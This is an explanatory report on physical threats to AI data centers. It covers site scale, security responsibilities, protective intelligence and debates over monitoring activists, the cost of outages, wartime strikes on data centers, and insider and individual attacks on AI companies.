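# Physical threats to AI data centers: why AI companies monitor them and how they handle the risk of violence and sabotage

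## What is being protected, and which teams watch for threats

AI data centers house the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, depend on a fairly small number of very large data centers. Since 2025, people have threatened these companies' employees, a man has allegedly thrown a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Iran has attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Many more people have opposed the industry peacefully, through marches and campaigns against new sites. The developers and their suppliers employ security teams to distinguish threats from peaceful opposition. Much of the public argument about those teams is over whom they watch and on what grounds.

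The industry calls its chips and data centers "compute". The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets that each draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. A single building can hold tens of thousands of graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work, so it needs a great deal of electricity and cooling around the clock. A company can copy a program to another city, but a data center stays at one address, where anyone with satellite pictures can watch it expand.

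### How large the sites are

The usual measure of a data center's size is IT power, the electrical capacity its computing hardware needs, in megawatts (MW). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates this for each site from satellite images, permits and company statements. It also converts each site's chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would do the same computing.

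The largest site that Epoch AI tracks is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, updated in October 2026, lists 18 working buildings, 1,037 MW of IT power, about 818,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $39.3 billion. Sixteen months earlier, the site had seven working buildings and 398 MW. Epoch expects another 14 buildings by early 2028, which would bring the campus to 1,925 MW and its capital cost to $72.9 billion. Amazon plans to use 1,200 acres and 2,200 MW, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Sherwood News, citing the New York Times, reports that this is enough power for a million homes. Amazon's figure is probably higher than Epoch's because IT power excludes cooling and other overhead, which Epoch estimates adds 20 to 50%.

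Project Rainier extends beyond the Indiana campus, though people often use the name for that campus alone. Citing an unnamed source, Albergotti (2025) reported in the Semafor article *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Amazon had spread the project over Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi. Most of the chips did inference (answering users' requests), and Anthropic switched some of them to training new models in the evenings.

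OpenAI's counterpart is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists it at eight buildings, 824 MW, about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and a cost of $31.2 billion. Abilene has less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity because, on Epoch's figures, its Nvidia chips do more computation per megawatt than Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The evidence for six of the buildings is firm, because an Oracle executive told investors in September 2026 that the company had delivered them. Epoch included the last two by extrapolating from how long the earlier ones took.

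Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle first, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 second at about 946 MW, and Abilene third. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The order of the three sites is uncertain because Epoch reports that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. New Carlisle could well have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW, and Abilene's range overlaps with much of that. It is much clearer that computing power is concentrated in relatively few sites. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that 86 sites held 44% of the world's AI compute. By its count, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

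### Who guards which part

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI owns the chips at these two sites. Developers rent much of their compute. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus, reported that Anthropic had more than $417 billion of long-term commitments for 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity. By the time of the public filing, its long-term purchases and leases, mostly of compute, had reached $900.9 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX among the suppliers.

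Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it. Under its plan, called Anthropic Direct, outside partners still provide the real estate, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report by Fortune. Even at a site that served only Anthropic, another company would presumably control who enters.

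This leaves at least three parties with something to guard. The developer protects its offices, its staff and executives, and the models themselves. The operator, the company that runs the data center, is responsible for the fence, the on-site guards and the machinery inside. The power utility is responsible for the lines and substations that supply the site. Real sites divide these responsibilities less neatly. In Indiana, Amazon built the campus and owns the chips, so most of the operator's work falls to one company. In Abilene, OpenAI uses Oracle's chips in buildings that Crusoe built, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The electricity there comes partly from on-site gas and partly from the public grid, so the utility is responsible for only some of the supply. Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the site next door.

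Contracts between these companies presumably settle who pays for guards and who alerts whom in an emergency. The companies have said little publicly about those terms, so the three-way split is an inference from who owns and runs what.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists weaknesses for which several vendors and providers share responsibility among the most urgent to fix, and notes that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers. The report is concerned with Chinese and Russian state agencies, but shared responsibility also matters when the threat is a lone person with a grievance. He will probably write to the AI developer, whose name he knows, while a data center he decides to visit will probably belong to another company, so a warning helps only if the developer passes it on to that company.

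### Two jobs called threat intelligence

Inside an AI company the phrase "threat intelligence" covers two jobs that mostly have little to do with each other.

Misuse threat intelligence means finding and stopping people who use a company's models for crime, espionage or other harm. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team does this by studying users of Claude, the company's chatbot, most of whom will never go near an Anthropic building. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). In one case, the team traced hackers it links to Russian espionage, who had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The team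 disrupts such operations, improves the safeguards on Anthropic's models and, when it thinks it appropriate, shares its findings with the authorities and other companies.

Protective intelligence means collecting and assessing information about physical threats to an organisation's people and sites. Anthropic advertised for an analyst in this field to investigate worrying messages and "persons of concern", and to brief the staff who protect executives before a trip or a public event. Much of the information such analysts use is open-source intelligence, which comes from news, social media, public records and other public sources. A security operations center supports the analysts, with staff who watch alerts about the company's people and sites at all hours. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* cites an Anthropic spokesman as saying that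 the company has run round-the-clock security since 2024.

Anthropic has revealed more about its threat monitoring than its rivals have, through its hiring, interviews and filing. That isn't evidence that it watches people more closely than OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI do. OpenAI did not respond to the Journal's questions.

The two jobs overlap when a user types a threat into the chatbot. In August 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that Anthropic had gone to the city's police about a man who told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. Daniel Boguslaw, who retold the case in The American Prospect the following month, stressed that, according to the Standard, Anthropic would not show the police the messages, citing its own policy. A case like this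 needs both the staff who look for misuse, who can see what the man wrote to the chatbot, and protective staff, who are more likely to know whether he has come to the office before or where Amodei will be on a given day. A conversation with a chatbot also feels private to the person typing, unlike a public post on social media.

Protective intelligence covers the company's own people and buildings, so it has no obvious role when a violent user has no grievance against the company. Mother Jones (2026) describes such a case at OpenAI. A group of employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user, and the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

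Protective teams repeatedly collect information, assess it, warn someone or act, and then review the case. Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations center, gave an example in a podcast interview that Boguslaw found. An executive was travelling to a large city, and Samdesk, a firm that sells alerts about unfolding events, detected a planned protest there and later a change in its timing (collect). The team saw that the executive would encounter the crowd on leaving a meeting (assess). With about 60 minutes' notice, it chose another route and a service entrance at the hotel (act). Teams later return to a case to close it or keep it open in case things get worse (review). When the case is a person, Anthropic does this through what its spokesman called a "person-of-interest process". A person of interest is someone whose behaviour a security team records and periodically reviews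 because it may become dangerous. The spokesman said that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people whose conduct the company later reported to police.

### Protest, civil disobedience, threat, sabotage and attack

In Ellison's story, nobody had threatened anyone, and the organisers had even changed their timing because of a permit. Security teams pay attention to a lot of lawful behaviour, so the words for different kinds of opposition need to be chosen carefully.

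A protest is a public and lawful show of opposition. Groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI, which want to halt or slow the development of AI, have demonstrated outside the San Francisco offices of several developers. Some of the guards at those offices also demonstrated there in September 2026. Boguslaw describes their union rally, held over stalled pay talks after the guards had authorised a strike, and an email from Anthropic advising employees to work from home. A protest can change a company's security plans for the day without putting anyone in danger.

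Civil disobedience is breaking a law openly and without violence to make a point, usually expecting to be arrested. In February 2025, police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of an OpenAI office in San Francisco. Locking the doors was unlawful and a nuisance to people who wanted to get in or out, but much less serious than hurting them.

A threat is a statement or an act that signals an intention to do harm. In June 2026 an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund wrote to Anthropic that he would come to its office with his pistol, and the company reported him, according to police records seen by The Wall Street Journal. American law uses a narrower term, "true threat", for a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence, which free speech does not protect. Many hostile remarks do not meet that definition. Other cases are hard to classify even in person. On April 15, 2026,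 a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby, held out an envelope with an executive's name on it and told the guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. His words were literally a warning, but a guard would have to treat them as a possible threat too. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest.

Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disrupting a facility or the power, cooling and networks it needs. IAPS describes a hypothetical scenario in which a hostile state tampers with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation.

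An attack is actual or attempted violence. The clearest example at an AI developer is the firebombing of April 2026. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson over the incendiary device at Altman's house, and he has pleaded not guilty. He also went to OpenAI's headquarters and, according to the criminal complaint quoted in Fortune (2026), told security staff there that he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". States also carry out attacks. Help Net Security reports that on March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain, causing regional outages. An attack can also be sabotage, as when a bomb stops a data center.

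The dispute is mostly about the milder end of this range. In a job advertisement that Boguslaw quotes, Anthropic listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime among the global threats that a new intelligence specialist would track. Federal agencies have begun to circulate memorandums about "anti-tech extremism", a label for violence, or support for violence, motivated by opposition to technology. The American Prospect (2026) argues that the agencies also apply the label to lawful speech and assembly. According to the Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*, Anthropic rejected Boguslaw's account and described an ordinary physical-security function in which activism is one of many categories of risk. That answer is persuasive in the case of the hotel entrance, because a security team has to know about a march to steer a car around it, but it is much less persuasive if the team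 keeps a file on the march's organiser.

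## What the loss of a data center would cost an AI company

How much monitoring is reasonable depends partly on how much a company stands to lose. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns in that section that if it lost a large facility, or one had a serious outage, the rest of its infrastructure might not be able to make up for it, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

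Anthropic also warns about opposition to new data centers. Most of its sites are in the United States, which leaves it exposed to American power failures, changes in regulation and moratoriums (temporary bans on building). It describes the opposition as more organized and better coordinated across jurisdictions than before, and thinks its prominence may draw particular attention to projects linked to it. These statements come from TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, which relays Dow Jones Newswires and adds that Anthropic is expanding abroad to depend less on one country. According to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, the company also expects regulatory hurdles in securing power if people think it is raising their electricity bills or harming the environment.

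Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. A long list helps protect a company from investors who later complain that they weren't warned. So the warning about large facilities is good evidence that Anthropic could not promise investors full redundancy, but weak evidence that it expects to lose a site.

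### What stops when a site goes down

Customers would be the first to notice the loss of a data center. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's revenue is largely consumption-based, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. When Claude is unavailable, businesses that pay per request pay nothing, but Anthropic still owes most of its bills. Monthly subscribers probably won't cancel over an afternoon's outage, though they may after a month of poor service.

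Losing a data center would mainly delay training. Developers save copies of a half-trained model at intervals, so a sudden stop destroys only the work done since the last save, if that copy survives. The training run then has to wait for other chips. A developer with several sites has some choice about which work to delay. Anthropic already switches some chips between training and serving customers, so after losing a site it could presumably postpone training to keep serving customers.

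The cost would then show up months later, when the next model was late. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from the newsletter thezvi, connects the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' in practical use. If a few months of weaker models can slow growth that much, a late model could cost more than the outage that delayed it.

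A data center can stop working without any damage to the building that holds the chips. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so if cooling fails, the operator must shut them down quickly, even if the power supply is fine. Batteries and generators can bridge a short power cut, but a site that draws as much power as a large city cannot run on them indefinitely. The site also needs outside network links to receive users' questions and send answers, and internal links so that the thousands of chips training one model can keep exchanging results. A fault in one part of that internal network can hold up the rest. A security plan that covers only the fence and the front door therefore leaves out much of what keeps the site running, including some equipment that belongs to the power utility.

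### Why replacement is slow

Anthropic could afford to replace a great deal, but it would have trouble finding replacements to buy. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as thezvi notes.

The most advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan, and Anthropic tells investors that natural disasters, tension with China, trade restrictions or power-grid failures could interrupt supply. The company says in Newsbeast that efforts to make such chips elsewhere, including in the United States, are still at an early stage. Large power transformers, which convert grid electricity to a voltage a site can use, are another bottleneck. Manufacturers usually build them to order, and buyers have often waited two years or more.

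SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, reports building times in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its share offering. It had the first cluster of chips at its Colossus data center working in 122 days, inside the shell of an old factory, and the first at Colossus II in 91. It also cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on empty land. The 91 days are a best case, since they cover only a first cluster and SpaceX already had its chips and power lined up, while a company replacing a destroyed site might have neither.

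Renting capacity instead would be quicker, but there is little to spare. SpaceX told regulators in June 2026 that if its agreements with Anthropic ended, it could easily find other customers because computing for frontier AI was so scarce (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). The same scarcity would make it harder for Anthropic to replace a site it lost.

### What one day costs

The same agreements give a rough price for a day of computing. In its prospectus, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing at Colossus and Colossus II, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the same terms. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX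 S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. At the full rate, that is $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day.

That figure is out of date because the two companies amended their agreements between May and October. Anthropic now expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, probably in December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the passage from the S-1. The new rate is about $102 million a day. The table shows the price, at each rate, of the computing Anthropic would go without if it lost all of the capacity.

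| Time without the capacity | At $1.25 billion a month | At $3.1 billion a month |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $41 million | $102 million |
| One week | $288 million | $713 million |
| Three months | $3.75 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Two years | $30 billion | $74.4 billion |

These sums are rent, which differs from the damage an outage would cause. If the clusters went offline, Anthropic might not owe the fee, depending on the contracts' outage terms. SpaceX would then lose the $41 million, and Anthropic would lose the value of the work it had planned to run on the clusters. Anthropic presumably expects that work to be worth at least the rent, since it signed the contracts.

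The largest cost missing from the table is lost revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That is about $1.82 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing. At this ratio, losing $41 million of computing in a day would cost about $75 million in sales.

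This method is crude because some of the computing trains new models and earns nothing yet. It fails at the newer rate, where it gives about $186 million a day, because the whole company averaged only about $183 million a day in the third quarter and has plenty of computing besides SpaceX's. Anthropic is evidently renting capacity ahead of demand. But according to The Deep Dive, the SpaceX capacity is used mainly to serve Claude subscribers, so customers would probably notice its loss quickly.

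The table also leaves out repairs, which would fall mostly on the owner of the buildings and chips, and any losses that Anthropic's customers suffer in their own businesses. For most incidents, though, it overstates the cost. A fire or a cut cable may stop one hall while the rest of the site keeps running, and losing a tenth of the capacity for a day would cost about $4 million at the older rate. Some of the work is also only delayed, since a customer who cannot process a batch of documents on Tuesday may well pay Anthropic to do it on Wednesday.

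### Theft of a model, and harm to people

An intruder can do serious damage without stopping any machines by copying a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips could run the model without the safeguards and account bans that Anthropic relies on to prevent misuse. A company can rebuild a burnt hall, but it has no way to undo the theft of the weights and may not discover it for months.

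Anthropic warns investors about state-sponsored hackers, employees pressured to hand over data and people who might take jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Most of these threats involve networks and staff accounts. An attack through physical access is less likely, but someone who can touch the machines may be able to get around defences built against remote hackers.

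This is hard to price. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. That presumably covered both training and serving users, and a thief would get the benefit of part of it without paying. If the thief worked for a hostile government, other harms might be greater than the commercial loss.

Estimates of financial loss also leave out harm to people. Large data centers contain high-voltage equipment, batteries and often fuel, so deliberate damage could injure technicians, guards and construction workers. Nearby homes may depend on the same substation as the data center, so an attack on its power supply could cut off their electricity too. A company would therefore have reason to take a credible threat seriously even if it could quickly replace every chip.

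### How much other sites could absorb

Anthropic has spread its computing over many suppliers, so a single fire could not disable all of it. According to Wall Street Journal figures cited in thezvi, it plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31 billion with Microsoft, and up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. It already uses both Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, which makes it easier to move work from one supplier to another.

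However, spreading contracts across sites does not guarantee spare machines. AI chips are too expensive to leave idle, so the surviving sites would probably be busy when the accident happened. Anthropic cannot cancel about 80% of its planned computing spending, or must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity, according to IBTimes UK, which cites a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus. Paying for reserve capacity on top of that would be hard to justify. Relying on the surviving sites would probably mean rationing, with slower answers, tighter limits on use and postponed training.

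OpenAI looked more dependent on a single supplier in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its services) went to Microsoft. It relies on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. But Microsoft has many data centers, so depending on it is much less dangerous than depending on one building.

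Copying a model to another site helps protect a company against an outage, but the weights must be present wherever the model runs, so each added site is another place they could be stolen from.

Even a generous insurance policy would not replace the computing capacity lost with a data center. It would pay out money, which Anthropic already has plenty of. Property insurance would pay the owner, which at New Carlisle is Amazon, and Anthropic would need its own cover for lost income. Insurers commonly exclude acts of war, so a policy might not cover damage like that from the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports, but that warning concerns harm that AI might cause, which could far exceed the value of any building.

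### Violence compared with lawful delay

At a site this size, a three-month blackout would deprive Anthropic of computing worth $3.75 billion at the older SpaceX rate. The company would lose the same amount if a county took three months longer than expected to decide on a permit, and such delays are much more common.

In September 2026, Oracle invoked force majeure over a campus in New Mexico that was supposed to provide computing for OpenAI. Force majeure is a contract term that excuses a company when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. Raimonde reports that regulatory setbacks and opposition from environmental groups had made it harder for Oracle to secure power, but she gives no figure for the cost. The firebombing of Altman's house, by contrast, did not reduce OpenAI's computing capacity.

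In an example with invented odds, a construction delay causes a much larger average loss than an attack. A site has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that destroys it completely, and replacing it takes two years. The lost computing would be worth $30 billion at the older rate, and the buildings and equipment would cost another $39.3 billion, which is Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle. The average loss is then about $69 million a year. If the same site, before it opened, had an even chance of a three-month delay from permits or local opposition, the average loss from that would be nearly $1.9 billion. The yearly chance of total destruction would have to be about one in 37 for the two losses to match. Even this overstates the loss from an attack, because rent pays for equipment and so some of the cost is counted twice.

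An attack can be more disruptive than a delay in construction because it comes without notice and interrupts work in progress. A delay usually comes with some warning, so the developer can look for capacity elsewhere, and no customers depend on the site yet. But a moratorium can hold up many projects at once, and companies spend money to avoid opposition as well as losing money to it. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, according to IBTimes UK, though it was still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centers.

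On these figures, lawful delay is probably a larger financial risk for an AI company than physical attack, perhaps by a wide margin. Protective intelligence can still be worth its cost, because a few analysts are cheap next to even $69 million a year, and because their first job is to keep people from getting hurt. But the risk of delay also gives a company a strong commercial reason to learn what its lawful opponents are planning. Advance notice of a campaign against a permit would be far more useful to the staff who negotiate with the county than to security guards. Campaigners who find that a security team has been following their group cannot easily tell whether the information was meant for the guards or the negotiators.

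## Attacks and threats so far

Armed forces have done nearly all the serious physical damage to data centers. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have each struck data centers since March 2026. In the United States, the violence linked to AI has come from individuals, who mostly went to the homes of people they blamed. Insiders pose a separate danger because they can steal a company's secrets without damaging anything.

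### States at war

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, by Connor Martin, relays Amazon's account of how Iranian drones damaged its Gulf data centers in March 2026, early in the Iran war. The strikes hit the buildings and disrupted their power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had backups or could still copy their data, and resumed work from other regions.

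Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi in which OpenAI is a partner. The campus was originally planned to cover ten square miles, but the project is now reportedly under review. Martin links to a Reuters report that the Emirates revised the plan after the Iranian attacks. If that is right, the strikes on Amazon's buildings helped change the plan for a site that Iran had only threatened.

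The danger in the Gulf continues. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. It may well resume. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), the New York Times reported on October 21 that the American and Israeli militaries had prepared plans for new strikes on Iran after the US midterm elections. Martin argues that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google cannot reasonably promise customers in the region that the disruption won't happen again.

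Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centers in earnest in September 2026. A Russian pro-war blogger quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) wrote that both sides had treated such attacks as an informal red line until Moscow crossed it. Ukraine retaliated within weeks. The table combines the Kyiv Independent's account with dates from América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*.

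| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Place | What the attacker hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Iran | United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Three Amazon data centers, one of them by debris |
| September 23 | Russia | Kyiv | A data center with equipment of the internet provider UTELS; about 100,000 households had their internet disrupted |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Sasovo, Ryazan region | A Yandex data center with two of the company's three supercomputers |
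| October 9 | Ukraine | Kaluga | A Yandex data center |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Vladimir | A Yandex data center |
| October 14 | Ukraine | Balakovo, Saratov region | A Sberbank data center still under construction |
| October 18 | Ukraine | St Petersburg | A data center serving the social network VKontakte |

LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (November 2026) puts the October total slightly higher, at six of the 12 large data centers that Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte's parent company VK have in Russia. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine along with payment, taxi, delivery and cloud services, and Sberbank is the country's largest bank. Russians lost access to payments, online orders and taxi rides, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings.

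Outsiders can't measure the damage well, because the owners have said little about it. Most experts expect repairs to take months, if not years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Russia has to import most of the equipment, and sanctions make that slower and more expensive. Reports differ on the effects of the Sberbank strike. A company executive said it had not affected services, according to a Politico report relayed by Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, but LB.ua describes problems with Sberbank's services and its AI model GigaChat. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of web traffic, found that the bots had mostly moved to other hosts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data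 centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*.

Customers fared much better where the owner kept spare capacity far away. The Russian attack of September 23 destroyed a Kyiv data center of the web-hosting company MiroHost, possibly the same building that housed the UTELS equipment. MiroHost's president said in an interview for *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the staff were in a shelter elsewhere during the strike. Only about one customer in 20 suffered, because MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Yandex had rehearsed the loss of one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three in four days. Russian rules require companies to store data inside the country, and a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centers are in and around Moscow,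 within reach of Ukrainian drones.

A frontier AI developer would find it hard to copy MiroHost. Hosting ordinary websites takes little computing, so a small company can reserve some abroad, but AI developers have few spare chips anywhere. Yandex's experience also shows why a plan for losing one building may fail in a war. An enemy can choose to attack several sites that back each other up, whereas an accident usually disables only one.

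The strikes have probably had little effect on the global AI race. Martin cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China. The loss may still be serious for Russia because Yandex's supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, an older American chip that the country will struggle to replace.

Whether any of these strikes was lawful depends on what the buildings were used for. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, told Politico that a data center is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and destroying it brings a concrete military advantage. A data center that stores secret military information or runs military AI tools could qualify. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, believes the strikes on Russian data centers probably broke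 international humanitarian law. According to the same report, Ukraine aimed to disrupt military planning and communications.

Under Mačák's conditions, the more armed forces use commercial models, the stronger an enemy's argument for attacking the data centers that run them, even if nearly all the users are civilians. Security guards and analysts can do little about a missile, so a company's main choices are where it builds and whom it serves.

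### Insiders and spies

Perimeter security doesn't stop employees, who already have access. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was plugged into a USB port, and its contents were encrypted. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to Quinn in *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*.

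PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) relays details from the criminal complaint. Investigators believe someone installed the device around September 28, two days before staff found it. Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, had no permission to enter the room. Prosecutors say he had searched an internal tool for building addresses, room capacities, calendars and executives' whereabouts. On October 5, cameras allegedly recorded him entering the room and looking behind the television. The same day, security officers opened an unattended bag elsewhere in the building and found his identity card, his wallet and a similar recorder.

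OpenAI fired him. While the FBI was still investigating, the company said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and work out who had planted it. It also said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

The FBI's director, Kash Patel, presented the arrest as part of the bureau's counterintelligence work, which deals with foreign spying, but the charge is narrower and concerns intercepting speech. Investigators have not established whether anyone received a recording or directed the operation. An employee might secretly record executives for a foreign government, for a competitor, for money or for personal reasons. Alfozan's nationality doesn't establish a motive, and he has not been convicted of anything.

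An older case at Google concerned the data centers themselves. In March 2024, prosecutors charged Google software engineer Linwei Ding with stealing trade secrets about the architecture of the company's AI supercomputers and the software that runs them. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm* reports that he allegedly uploaded 500 files from his work laptop over a year while a Chinese technology company secretly paid him $14,800 a month. Prosecutors later raised the number of files to more than a thousand and added seven counts of economic espionage, according to Tweakers' *Ex-Google-werknemer is in de VS aangeklaagd voor spionage voor China*. The files included details of Google's AI chips. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts.

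Some insiders get hired under false identities. Anthropic's share-offering document mentions such applicants as a risk. In 2025, a judge sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans use stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. Prosecutors said the scheme earned money for the North Korean government. Remote workers cannot touch a server, so they mostly threaten data and software. Someone hired on site under a false identity would be a more direct physical threat.

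### Individuals and small groups

People plotted against data centers before the current AI boom. In 2021, Seth Pendley, a Texan, planned to bomb an Amazon data center in Virginia, hoping to knock out much of the internet. The Justice Department says that a member of the public reported his online posts to the FBI and that an undercover agent later gave him fake explosives. The FBI arrested him that April, he pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. His grievance was with the government and had nothing to do with AI.

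The most serious attack on an AI executive came on April 10, 2026, when a firebomb set fire to a gate at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Less than an hour later, prosecutors say, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, with a chair. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), says police found him with incendiary devices, kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". It called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors and listed names and supposed addresses. According to prosecutors, he also wrote in it that he had tried to kill Altman and asked others to join him. He had emailed a version to his former college in Texas that day.

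He faces state and federal charges. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) announced the state charges, which also include several other felonies. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The US attorney said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. In April, a state judge called him a danger to the public and kept him in custody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, the Associated Press reported.

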